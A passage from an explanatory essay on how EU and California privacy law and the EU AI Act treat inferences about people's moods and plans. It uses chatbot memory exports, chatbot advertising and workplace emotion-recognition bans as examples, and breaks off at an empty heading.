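The second half of the right applies after the company has drawn the inference. A person could object that the inference is wrong or based on unreliable or invasive data, and could supply more information. If the company can check the fact, such as whether the person owns a home, Wachter and Mittelstadt expect it to correct any mistake. If the inference is a prediction, such as that the person will default on a loan within five years, the person can only try to persuade the company, which makes the final decision.

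This makes the right to challenge fairly weak on its own. An employee whose employer has labelled her likely to resign would have to argue about whether she will, which few employees would want to do. The advance justification is more powerful because it could prevent even a true inference.

### Are opinions about a person personal data?

The rights to see, correct and delete data apply only to personal data, so a person has these rights over a company's opinion of her only if that opinion counts as personal data. Wachter and Mittelstadt base much of their criticism on two judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), both decided under the directive that the GDPR replaced.

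The first is *YS* (2014), a judgment of the CJEU's Third Chamber. Three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the "minute" in their files, an internal document in which a case officer set out the applicant's details and analysed the case. The Court held that details such as name, ethnicity and religion were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the analysis was information about how the authority had applied the law, and that an applicant could not check its accuracy and demand a correction. The authority could also withhold the document itself if it gave a full and intelligible summary of the personal data in it.

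Three years later, in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU took a broader view of personal data. Nowak, a trainee accountant, had failed an exam and wanted to see his marked script. The Court held that opinions and assessments can be personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person, and that this covered his answers and the examiner's comments. Nowak could not use the right of correction to change his wrong answers, because accuracy depends on why the data were collected, and an exam is meant to record what a candidate knew at the time, including mistakes. He could use it if the examiners had mixed up the scripts, or if the comments did not accurately record what the examiner thought.

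Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that *Nowak* expanded the range of inferences that count as personal data but gave people little power over them. On their reading, both judgments leave disputes about the quality of an assessment to other procedures, such as exam appeals. Private companies often have no such procedure, so a customer may have nowhere to appeal a shop's inference that she is depressed.

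Wachter and Mittelstadt's reading may be too pessimistic about moods. An examiner's comment is meant to record the examiner's opinion, so it can be accurate even if the opinion is unfair. A company that stores "low mood" usually wants to know how the customer feels. Because the Court judges accuracy by the data's purpose, that entry is inaccurate if she feels fine. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that future judgments could extend the right to correction to some inferences, especially where the company and the person are not adversaries. The EU's data protection authorities had already gone further in guidance that does not bind the Court, saying that people could correct a profile or score as well as the data behind it. A patient could, for example, add information to a prediction that she will develop heart disease.

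### What the GDPR's rights cover

A person can use these rights only if she knows that a company has inferred something about her. The GDPR requires a company to inform people when it collects data from them, and usually when it obtains their data from someone else. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that a company that draws an inference itself does neither, so it may never have to tell her about it. She can still ask for her data, but she has to know which company to ask.

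*Tell me something new* (Custers and Vrabec, 2024) examines each right separately. It distinguishes the facts a company infers about someone from the categories or profiles it places them in.

| GDPR right | Inferred facts | Categories and profiles |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Ambiguous | Partly |
| To see the data | Partly | Partly |
| To correct it | No | No |
| To delete it | Yes | No |
| To object, including to automated decisions | Yes | Yes |

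Custers and Vrabec disagree with the authorities' guidance on correction, so a person who disputes an inferred mood cannot be sure whether she can have it corrected. They also explain that if the rights do not cover inferences, people who request their data may learn nothing new.

### California's answer

California's consumer privacy law is more explicit. Its definition of personal information includes inferences drawn to build a consumer's profile, including a psychological one. A state legislator asked whether consumers could therefore see inferences that a business had generated itself. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, state attorney general Rob Bonta and his deputy Susan Duncan Lee (2022) said that consumers could.

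Their test has two parts. The business must have drawn the inference from a kind of information the statute lists, such as purchases, online activity, location or biometric data. It must also use the inference to create a profile, which they take to mean predicting a significant characteristic of the consumer. A shop that works out a customer's full zip code to deliver a parcel, and then deletes it, has not created a profile.

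A consumer's right to see inferences about them does not depend on whether the business got the underlying information from them, bought it from a broker or found it in public records. They would therefore have the same right to see a profile of their moods whether it was based on a headband, a watch, a shopping history or a chat log.

The legislator's letter had suggested that a business does not "collect" an inference that it produces itself. Bonta and Lee replied that the right to know covers information collected "about" a consumer, not only information collected from her. But they describe the deletion right as covering information that a business collects "from" consumers, so a Californian might be able to see an inference without being able to have it deleted. The opinion does not settle whether the deletion right covers inferences.

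Voters later strengthened the law. Since January 2023, Californians have been able to ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information, and a new privacy agency shares enforcement with the attorney general. But the law exempts government bodies, nonprofits and many small businesses. According to the attorney general's opinion, consumers can sue only over certain data breaches, so if a company ignores a request, the consumer has to rely on the regulators. The opinion is advisory, and a court may reject it.

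### An access request to the chatbot company

Suppose the chatbot company in the earlier example inferred that the woman is in a low mood and intends to leave her job, saved both inferences, and passed them to her employer. She now asks the company for her data.

Real requests give some idea of what she would receive. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed ChatGPT data that 80 people had obtained under the GDPR and donated to research. The files included their conversations, with times and other details. But to find what ChatGPT had saved to its memory, the researchers had to search the conversation records for messages to an internal tool. They found 2,050 entries, 96% of which ChatGPT had created without an explicit request from the user. A language model classified 52% of the entries as containing psychological information, such as a user's fear of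 failure when making major career decisions.

An access request can produce a record of someone's mental states. However, Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the ChatGPT memories they examined were directly grounded in what the user had told it. A user's export might include both grounded memories and guesses, and the user would have to work out which were guesses. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* makes the same distinction, labelling memories as stated or inferred.

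Companies may also keep broader profiles. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces a prompt that made ChatGPT print a profile based on past chats, with headings such as "Helpful User Insights". The files that Dash and colleagues describe do not include such a profile, though their list is not complete. The Local Stack, a blog, reports that Anthropic answered one man's request with 24 kilobytes of conclusions about him. One was that his probation period was his "only escape window" before Italy's unemployment benefit rules trapped him in his job. This is one person's account and may not be typical, but the conclusion about his job closely resembles the secret in the example.

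Under the GDPR, the woman should receive her messages and the two saved inferences, which count as personal data under the reasoning in *Nowak*. The company should also tell her that it passed them to her employer. She might not learn why it linked her late-night recipe requests to low mood, because the company could argue that its reasoning is like the legal analysis in *YS*. She also would not receive an inference that the company used in a single reply and never stored.

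Her rights over the two saved entries differ between the EU and California.

| What she wants | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| To see them | Yes, unless an exception such as trade secrecy applies | Yes, if the company used them to build a profile and no exception applies |
| To correct them | Disputed | Yes, if they are inaccurate |
| To delete them | Probably, if the company no longer needs them or she successfully objects | Doubtful, because the company did not collect them from her |

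Correction helps only if the company is wrong. If she has just been dieting and working late, she could ask the company to change "low mood". But she does intend to resign, so the other entry is accurate, and complaining about it might draw attention to it.

Deletion would be more useful. ChatGPT already lets users delete saved memories without making a legal request. But if the company keeps her messages, it can draw the same inference again, so she would also have to delete the messages or object to further analysis. In California, she would have a stronger claim to delete the messages, because she supplied them, than to delete the conclusions, which may worry her more. Even after deletion under either law, her employer would still know what it had read.

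### Trade secrets

Custers and Vrabec note that companies may argue that their profiles are corporate secrets because a competitor could use them to reverse-engineer the software. The GDPR gives this argument some support, because a person's right to a copy of her data must not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets.

Bonta and Lee say that a business has to disclose what its algorithm concluded about a consumer, but not the algorithm itself. Commenters repeatedly raised concerns about trade secrets while the state was drafting its rules, but none gave a concrete example of an inference that was a trade secret or would expose one. A business may still withhold a trade secret, but it has to prove that the secret exists and explain its refusal, not just make a blanket claim that the information is "proprietary."

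A single entry such as "Plans to leave her job" tells a competitor almost nothing about how the model works. The trade secret objection is stronger against the advance justification that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose, because a company would have to describe its data and methods, and competitors could learn which signals are worth collecting. A regulator could reduce this risk by reading the full justification in confidence and publishing only a summary.

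### Inferences that people never hear about

Solove thinks the idea of individual control fails once companies can infer things that people never disclosed. A right to challenge Target's pregnancy predictions, for example, would have been useless to shoppers who didn't know the company was making them.

Wachter and Mittelstadt would require companies to give notice before they use high-risk inferences widely. In principle, that closes the gap, but Solove also points out that most people do not read privacy notices. The duty to justify an inference avoids this problem if someone other than the company checks the justification. Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest including the proportionality test in the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for some processing, if there is enough outside review. A regulator could then stop an unreasonable inference before any customer knew to complain.

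### Accuracy as a reason to collect more

A duty to make inferences reliable could encourage companies to collect more data. If a chatbot company cannot reliably detect low mood from messages, the obvious improvement is to add heart rate and sleep data from a watch. Challenging an inference could also give the company more data, because the woman might have to disclose her diet, working hours and medical history to show that she is not depressed.

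The proposal does address this, because reliability is only one of the three things a company must establish, and more intrusive data makes it harder to show that the basis for the inference is acceptable. But the proposal does not specify how much accuracy would justify how much intrusion. Error rates are much easier to measure than acceptability, so regulators may give accuracy too much weight. Accuracy can also do harm, as it did to the woman whose employer correctly inferred that she planned to leave.

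### Moods that have passed

Companies normally have a month to answer a request under the GDPR, and between 45 and 90 days in California. A low mood may be over by then. An entry that reads "low mood, 3 to 16 March" would still be accurate, much as Nowak's wrong answers remained an accurate record of his exam. But if it just reads "low mood", it suggests that she still feels that way, so she has a better case for correcting it. Bonta and Lee note that outdated inferences can be especially painful when they concern sensitive subjects such as pregnancy or addiction.

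A right to deletion suits inferred moods better than a right to correction. In *Nowak*, the Court said that an exam candidate might be entitled to have his answers and the examiner's comments destroyed once nobody could challenge the result, because they were no longer needed. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that inferred a user's low mood to soften its replies has little reason to keep that inference a month later.

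A legislature could go further and require companies to delete inferred moods after a set time, with an exception for people who want a long-term record, such as users of a mood-tracking app. People would then not have to discover an inference and ask for its removal. But deletion would not help someone whose employer received the inference on the day the company made it.

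## Regulating use, harm and context

Deleting an inference about an employee's mood does little for her if her employer has already seen it. She suffers from what the employer does next, and several writers want the law to focus on that, whatever data the employer started with. The possible tests differ, but usually give the same result. A rule about uses might forbid employers to act on guesses about their staff's moods, while a rule about harm would depend on whether the employee was worse off as a result. Under contextual integrity, a theory from information ethics, the test is whether her employer should have learned her mood at all.

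### Solove's case against categories

Daniel Solove made the main argument in *Data Is What Data Does*, the 2024 article in which he calls the sensitive data approach "a dead end". In outline, Solove reasons as follows:

1. Machine learning lets companies infer sensitive facts from most ordinary data.
2. Many privacy laws treat data as sensitive if it supports such an inference. Nearly all personal data may therefore be sensitive, which would mean that most organisations are already breaking the law.
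3. The categories are arbitrary in any case. No coherent theory explains what belongs on the list, and many categories have blurred edges.
4. The type of data therefore tells a regulator nothing useful on its own, and duties should be in proportion to the harm and risk that come from collecting, using or transferring the data.

Solove's claim about inference is true in a weak sense, because almost any record of behaviour provides some evidence about something sensitive. But the strength of that evidence varies widely. Llama 3.3 could usually infer from a ChatGPT history which country a user lived in, while Facebook Likes were a poor guide to how satisfied people were with their lives. Solove is right about most data if an inference only has to beat chance, but about much less if it has to be right most of the time.

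Whether the category of sensitive data expands to cover all other data depends on a law's wording. Solove's description fits the EU since the *OT* judgment, but not the British guidance or Washington's health data law, which both depend on what an organisation is trying to infer. A legislature can keep a list of sensitive data and stop it from expanding by narrowing the test.

Solove's best answer is that companies can evade a narrow test by using proxies. Suppose an insurer charges more to people who buy glucose tablets and sugar-free sweets. Diabetics pay more, but because the insurer never labels anyone diabetic, it might hold no health data under a test of intention. A harm-based rule handles this case better because it starts from the higher price.

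The complaint that the categories are arbitrary needs separate support, because being able to guess a customer's religion from his groceries is no argument against protecting religion. The GDPR understandably lists trade union membership, since employers have a long history of blacklisting union members. Its omissions are harder to defend. An employer can also punish an employee for planning to resign, and it is difficult to think of a principle that includes union membership but not plans to resign.

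Solove's conclusion goes too far if it means that data types are irrelevant. A clinic must decide how well to secure its files before it knows who might steal them, and a list of patients' HIV tests needs better protection than a list of their favourite colours. Solove can accept this, because the contents of a file are evidence of the risk it creates. The remaining dispute is whether a type of data should trigger duties automatically, before anyone weighs the circumstances. Speed limits work this way. The police do not have to prove that a particular driver was dangerous, even though some drivers could safely exceed the limit.

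### The business case for regulating uses

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025) makes recommendations based on a similar argument. The centre is a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, which funds it along with corporate members that include large technology companies. Some of these companies would benefit from looser rules on sensitive data, so readers have reason to check which parts of the argument are sound regardless of who funds the centre.

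The centre's strongest argument concerns discrimination. A bank has to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether its mortgage software rejects too many people of one ethnicity. The EU's AI Act lets developers use sensitive data to look for such bias, but only in high-risk systems, and it does not extend this permission to companies that deploy a system someone else built. The centre also describes self-driving cars, which need to distinguish a pedestrian in a wheelchair from a person sitting down, although the manufacturer cannot ask every passer-by for explicit consent.

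In both examples, the company uses sensitive data to benefit the people the data describes. That is a good reason to widen the exceptions to a list but a weaker reason to abandon the list, because a legislature could permit bias testing in all AI systems and still require consent for everything else.

The centre recommends that the law focus on sensitive uses instead of sensitive categories of data, and offer companies alternatives to consent. Developers would have to make reasonable efforts to filter out sensitive data they collect incidentally, but would not face a blanket ban on it. In return, companies would manage risks through a structured process, control their models' inputs and outputs, and respect individual rights.

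The centre argues that rules based on categories burden harmless processing and miss harmful practices. A legislature that accepted this argument would have to add duties as well as remove them, for example by restricting the use of ordinary purchase records to predict who will resign. If it only removed duties, people would have less protection than they have now.

Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong have some experience with more flexible rules. Under Canada's federal privacy law, sensitivity can depend on context and safeguards must match it, according to the centre. Singapore and Hong Kong have no formal definition of sensitive data, but their regulators have published guidance on types of information that need greater protection. This suggests that regulators find such lists useful even where legislation doesn't include one.

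A proposal from the World Economic Forum's council on neurotechnology similarly removes the distinction between brain data and other data but keeps "mental and health states" as a category. The council wants rules against harmful inferences "regardless of the data source". To make these rules workable, it asks for specific criteria for deciding when someone has inferred a mental or health state, with protection that depends on how sensitive the inference is and how someone uses it. One of the proposal's two authors, Thomas Oxley, is chief executive of Synchron, a neurotechnology company that would gain from a law that did not single out neural data.

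### What Girardi's case supports

José Muñoz, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues in an October 2026 essay for The Transmitter that governing brain data by its use would protect both basic researchers and the people whose data they study, "without freezing science". US states define brain data differently, which makes it harder for laboratories to collect and share recordings. A definition based on source also puts data from a sleep laboratory in the same category as data from a company that scores workers' moods, although few people would consider the two equally worrying.

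Muñoz begins with Guido Girardi's case against Emotiv. He contributed to a brief supporting Girardi. Girardi chose Emotiv's free licence, so he could not see his own brain recordings, which required a "Pro" licence. Emotiv kept recordings in its cloud even after a customer deleted their account. Its privacy policy also let it share them with third parties for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved.

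All these complaints concern what Emotiv did with the data, and Girardi could have made the same complaints about a pedometer. To that extent the case supports Muñoz. But it is a problem for anyone who wants the law to depend on harm, because Girardi won without showing that anyone had used the recordings against him. A defender of the harm test could reply that losing control of one's data is itself a harm, but then almost every unauthorised use would count as harmful, and the test would no longer separate serious cases from trivial ones.

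Rules about use and rules about harm should be assessed separately, though writers often recommend them together. A rule against keeping customers' recordings for unapproved purposes is fairly easy to apply, but applying a rule against keeping them in ways that cause harm requires judging the consequences.

### Systems that interpret and influence people

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, thinks a focus on data misses part of the problem. Its statement *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, September 2026) concerns "neuro-AI infrastructures", the devices, models, cloud services and business practices through which organisations collect brain data and reuse it to build and run AI products. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) describes the statement as a move away from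 individual devices and the privacy of neural data.

The group's main reason is that these systems could go beyond recording to infer hidden mental states, adapt to the person and influence her in a continuous loop. For example, a headset could detect that a student's attention is flagging, make the lesson more exciting and then measure her attention again. Limits on sharing data wouldn't prevent this, because the headset could do it without sending data to anyone. The student might also agree to the measurement without realising how much the headset was steering her. The group acknowledges that many such capabilities are still uneven, and wants rules in proportion to both present and plausible future abilities.

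This is a gap in rules about data, but "infrastructure" is hard to regulate. The headset's maker, the developer of its model and the school that bought it might each contribute to the influence on the student, and each could blame the others. A data protection law at least identifies an organisation that is responsible for the data. The group's call for a response across many areas of regulation won't protect anyone until it becomes specific duties for specific companies.

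The statement also compares the potential of these systems with that of large language models, which draw on and shape their users' thoughts and emotions. This comparison makes the brain sensor seem less important than the loop. A chatbot runs much the same loop with text alone when it detects a low mood in a user's messages, changes its tone and tracks how she responds.

### Contextual integrity

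The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity as an alternative to the idea that privacy means control over one's own information. On her account, each social setting has norms about where information may go, and a flow that breaks those norms is suspect. *Brain Data in Context* (Susser and Cabrera, 2023) applies the theory to brain data.

One example is a patient who tells her doctor something in confidence. She would probably not object if the doctor consulted a colleague about the diagnosis, but she would be outraged if he repeated the information at a dinner party or sold it to advertisers. The information is the same in each case, so a list of sensitive data cannot explain the difference.

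Nissenbaum describes every norm of information flow with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms of the transfer, such as confidentiality. To assess a new technology, one compares the flow it creates with the norm that applied before. If any parameter has changed, there is a presumption against the new flow. Some changes are improvements, so one then asks whether the new flow threatens the purposes of the setting.

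Susser and Cabrera's example is a doctor's office that replaces paper forms with an app. Patients' answers now also reach a cloud provider and perhaps the app's developer, which is enough to raise the presumption. The change is harmful if patients who learn of it start hiding symptoms, because doctors cannot treat symptoms they don't know about. In this theory, consent is only one of many possible terms on which information may flow.

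Brain recordings are hard to compare against established norms because society has none for them. Susser and Cabrera therefore consider possible harms and purposes in three settings. In healthcare, they worry that hospitals might leak or sell brain data and weaken patients' trust. In marketing, they note that most research has used willing participants in laboratories, and that companies with a commercial interest published much of the evidence for using brain data this way. Police might one day use brain scans to detect lies. People have already submitted results from such tests in US and Indian courts, though Susser and Cabrera see good reason to doubt those results.

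They conclude that these dangers are urgent but familiar, and that a separate campaign for brain privacy would divide people who should be working together. They also dispute that brain data deserves special treatment because nobody can control it. Much behaviour is habitual, and as long as few people wear brain sensors, hiding behaviour from companies is harder in practice than hiding brain activity.

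Unlike Solove's argument, contextual integrity still treats the type of information as relevant. It explains why a diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to an employer, and why the same employer may know an employee's bank details. Its weakness is that norms change. If companies sell people's data for long enough, people will come to expect it, and the comparison with existing practice will no longer reveal a problem. The question about purposes offers some protection, but people may disagree about those too. Susser and Cabrera accept that the theory cannot settle such disagreements, and regard it mainly as a way of describing them precisely.

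### Advertising based on chatbot conversations

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and adverts they see. Someone who chatted about hiking, for example, might see adverts for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people adverts.

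OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. The adverts would appear below an answer if they were relevant to the current conversation, and advertisers would not see what users had written. OpenAI said they would not appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Either company may have changed its practice since these announcements.

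Meta's exclusions closely follow the list in Article 9 of the GDPR, so they also leave out conversations about things like wanting to leave a job. OpenAI's mention of mental health comes closer to covering moods, but both companies' promises concern the topic of a conversation. When the woman in the earlier example asks for quick recipes at three in the morning, her topic is food. A system could learn that people who write at that hour are more likely to buy expensive chocolates, and show her some, without using an excluded topic or labeling her mood. The announcements don't show that Meta or OpenAI does this, but the promises wouldn't clearly prevent it.

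Contextual integrity gives a less certain answer than its supporters might hope, because the answer depends on which older practice one compares a chatbot to.

| Parameter | Search engine with adverts | Conversation with a doctor | Chatbot with adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and subject | The user | The patient | The user |
| Recipient | The search company | The doctor | The chatbot company |
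| Type of information | Short queries | Symptoms, habits and worries | Any of these, in full sentences |
| Terms | The company may use queries to choose adverts | Confidential, for the patient's care | Whatever the company's policy allows |

A chatbot differs from a search engine mainly in how much detail users give it, but it differs from a doctor in who receives the information and on what terms. Many people use chatbots both to look things up and to get medical advice, and they mention their health often enough to make the comparison with a doctor plausible. If users start to withhold worries because they expect adverts, the chatbot will give worse advice. Susser and Cabrera give the same reason for protecting patients' confidence. But adverts may pay for a service that some users could not otherwise afford.

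A harm test distinguishes more sharply between adverts. Advertising boots to a hiker is mostly harmless, but timing an offer for when someone is least able to resist it is much worse. Susser and Cabrera recall that Facebook drew criticism after leaked documents suggested it could infer when teenagers felt "anxious" or "overwhelmed". An advertiser who sold diet products to teenagers at those moments would be exploiting them, even if all their messages had been about something else.

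However, the harm to each person may be small. Suppose an advert timed for low moods persuades one extra person in a thousand to spend $20 on something she does not need. If ten million people see it, 10,000 of them spend a total of $200,000. No buyer is likely to sue over $20, and hardly any could prove that the timing caused the purchase. A harm-based law would have to let a regulator add up the losses of everyone affected.

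### Is harm too vague, and does it come too late?

Critics of the harm test say that nobody agrees on what counts as privacy harm. In *Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), Calo observed that few people had tried to define it, and that scholars mostly defined privacy itself and then described violations. Harm is even harder to define for inferences. Ohm's *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences* reviews work by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman, who suggests that inference can be harm but accepts that it can also be science. For example, a hospital might use a model to find patients at risk of relapsing into depression, and an insurer might use the same model to refuse them cover.

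A vague standard can still be workable, because courts already apply broad ones. US consumer law, for example, treats a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The law also does not always require a measurable injury. A person can sue for battery over an unwanted touch that leaves no bruise. A privacy law could likewise cover some acts without requiring measurable injury, such as telling an employer about a worker's inferred plans. But the more such acts a legislature names in advance, the closer its law comes to being a list of forbidden uses.

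The objection about timing is more serious. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software marked her as emotionally unstable, so a regulator that waits for her complaint may never receive one. Solove therefore includes risk as well as harm. Rules could require a company to assess the risk before it builds a product, and a regulator could intervene before anyone suffered. But the company would then be predicting the consequences of its own product, and it would have an interest in finding them mild. It would also have to consider what the data reveals, since inferred diagnoses create risks that shoe sizes do not.

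A harm test is also harder to enforce than a list. Regulators enforcing a list can check what data a company holds and whether it obtained consent. Under a harm test, they also have to find out how the company used the data and what happened to people as a result. They may struggle even to enforce a list, since the neurotechnology firms in the OECD study reported almost no contact with data protection authorities.

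Solove's argument implies that if most organisations are already breaking the rules on sensitive data, a clear duty has not made them comply, and regulators might do better to spend their limited time on the worst practices. This is a fair criticism of a category that covers almost everything, but it is much less persuasive against a narrow one. A headset company can find out before launch that it needs consent for EEG recordings, and its engineers can design the product accordingly. If they knew only that they must avoid disproportionate risk, they would have to guess what a regulator might later decide.

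A legislature could combine the two approaches by treating a list of sensitive data types as a rebuttable presumption. Health data would get extra protection unless the company showed that its use was low risk, as a bank testing for bias often could. Ordinary data would get extra protection if a regulator showed that its use was high risk, as it could for the insurer that looks for sugar-free sweets. Companies would still have a fairly clear starting point, though the largest would probably use lawyers to argue that all their uses were low risk.

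### The four routes under a harm test

A harm test gives the same result for all four routes in the running example, so it is more useful to compare its results for the company's two conclusions, that the woman's mood is low and that she plans to resign.

| Use | Low mood | Plan to resign |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer passes her over for promotion | Harmful | Harmful |
| An insurer raises her premium | Harmful | Probably irrelevant |
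| A chatbot softens its reply and keeps no record | Probably helpful | Irrelevant |
| A shop times adverts for her worst evenings | A small harm, repeated across many customers | Probably irrelevant |
| The company stores both conclusions and does nothing | A risk that depends on who could obtain them | A risk that depends on who could obtain them |

The main advantage of a harm test, shown in the right-hand column, is that it protects her plan to resign as fully as her mood when the employer acts on it. Rules based on source or content mostly leave that plan out. The test also protects her if the company is wrong about her plan. If she was preparing for a promotion, an employer who believed she was leaving might give it to someone else.

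The data source can still matter indirectly, because being required to wear a headband is a burden in itself and a less accurate source is more likely to lead to a damaging mistake. A regulator could consider both without giving any source special status.

A harm test and contextual integrity give different answers if the employer reacts kindly. Suppose he learns from the chatbot company that she intends to leave and offers her a pay rise, which she happily accepts. She is better off, so she has little to complain about under a harm test. The disclosure was still wrong under contextual integrity, because people who ask a chatbot for help with their notes do not expect the company to pass information to their manager, and would stop asking if they did. She also lost the chance to decide when to tell him, which might have earned her a larger rise.

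## Banning emotion inference in named settings

An employee who loses a promotion may never find out that a mood score played a part, so a law that requires proof of harm may not help her. A legislature can instead ban certain inferences in advance, in places where people cannot easily refuse them. The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, and California has enacted a similar ban for workplaces. But the European Commission interprets the EU ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. On that reading, the ban does not stop an employer from searching the text of staff emails for signs of unhappiness.

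### What the EU bans and why

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits the sale or use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, as Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) notes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on AI that infers emotions, with exceptions for well-specified uses such as health and research.

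The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. The first is that the systems are unreliable and may discriminate, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies. The second is the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee who dislikes a camera might have to give up her job to avoid it, whereas a shopper can go to another shop. *Teaching without emotions*, an article on the ban in education, makes the related point that students' daily lives can depend on a system's guesses about their inner states.

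The imbalance of power is a better basis for the ban than the technology's unreliability. If unreliability were the only problem, the ban should also cover shops and end once the technology improved. An employer who correctly detects resentment can do as much damage as one who guesses wrongly. But the argument from power applies to any data an employer might use, so limiting the ban to biometric data is hard to justify.

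The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, interpret the two settings broadly. Workplaces include virtual ones, and the ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education includes admissions tests and vocational training. A university student may use an app that infers her emotions to study a language on her own, but her university may not require her to use it.

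The Commission also interprets "emotion" broadly, so a company could not escape the ban by calling anger an "attitude". *Prohibited practices*, a list of examples from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, includes AI that monitors the attention of students or teachers. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions because the Act treats them as physical states. Software may record that a news presenter smiled, but may not infer from the smile that she is happy.

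### Medical and safety exceptions

The European Commission wants regulators to interpret the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Under the medical exception, a system used for therapy must be a certified medical device. This exception also allows tools that help autistic employees or students, or that improve accessibility for people who are blind or deaf. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use it to justify emotion recognition for preventing theft. An employer may measure anxiety in someone who works with dangerous machines or chemicals if a lapse would create a specific danger, but may not use the readings to assess that person's performance.

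Employers may not use the exceptions to monitor general wellbeing, or even to detect burnout or depression. This is the most debatable part of the Commission's interpretation, because an employer who spots burnout early could reduce someone's workload before she becomes ill. But employees cannot check what else a manager will do with the information, and he might decide they are too fragile for the next big project. Employers can offer confidential counselling without scoring anyone's mood, so the strict interpretation probably does employees little harm.

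### Voice, typing and writing

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 5 does not use this term or mention biometric data, so read literally, it would cover an employer who used AI to look for anger in staff emails.

The European Commission rejects the literal reading. It argues that the ban should be similar in scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, all of which require biometric data. It also wants all the prohibitions in Article 5 interpreted narrowly, because they carry the highest fines. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. If the Court agrees with the Commission, the ban will depend on the source of the data as well as the setting.

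The Commission's examples show where this puts the line.

| Practice | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition | Yes |
| It tracks customers' anger through their voices, for example to help staff cope | No |
| It analyses employees' voices for their own training, and the results cannot affect their jobs | No |
| Software infers the emotions of staff from voices and images in video meetings | Yes |
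| Software infers emotions from the way someone types | Yes |
| Software infers emotions from the content of written text | No |

A call centre could exploit the difference between the first and last rows. It is banned from using AI to judge from an employee's voice whether she resents her customers. But the ban does not appear to apply if the call centre transcribes the call and uses a language model to make the same judgment from the words alone.

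Commercial products already analyze text for signs of emotion. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes systems that analyze the content of speech and writing, as well as faces and voices, for emotions and attitudes. The Emotional AI Lab, a research group, also lists posts, messages and emojis among the sources such systems use, though it considers the systems' effectiveness highly debatable.

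Even the meaning of biometric data is uncertain. Under the GDPR, data counts as biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The AI Act omits that condition from its definition, but according to the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that under the GDPR's definition, the ban would not cover systems that detect emotions but can't identify anyone. The Commission prefers the AI Act's broader definition.

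Employees have some protection under the GDPR whichever definition applies. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data but stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinates. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to emails, but without a ban it would have to weigh the interests in each case.

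### Does the Act cover a chatbot that infers distress?

Outside work and education, the AI Act classes emotion recognition as high risk. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A chatbot that infers distress only from a user's words does not meet the definition of emotion recognition, so it will have these duties after that date only if it is high risk for another reason.

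Two other prohibitions in Article 5 could apply, because they do not depend on the type of data. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions. The other covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both require that the system materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company does not have to intend the distortion or the harm.

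Neither prohibition makes it unlawful to detect distress, so a chatbot may detect that a user is upset and soften its reply. The European Commission gives examples of what could break the rules, such as a companion app that makes its users so emotionally dependent that some become suicidal, or a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

The vulnerability rule covers fewer people than its name suggests. Disability means a long-term impairment, so chronic depression might qualify, but two weeks of low mood would not. Loneliness does not qualify either, since anyone can experience it. However, the Commission says exploiting loneliness could break the rule on manipulation.

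The requirement of significant harm excludes much more. The Commission describes as manipulative a hidden system that infers consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are likely to buy. But the Act prohibits such a system only if it is likely to cause significant harm. The advert timed for low moods in the previous section cost each of 10,000 people $20. The Commission would consider how many people were affected, but it also says the effect on each person must be material and significant, and a loss of $20 probably is not. EU consumer law may be more useful here because it has no such threshold.

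### Adverts based on sensitive data

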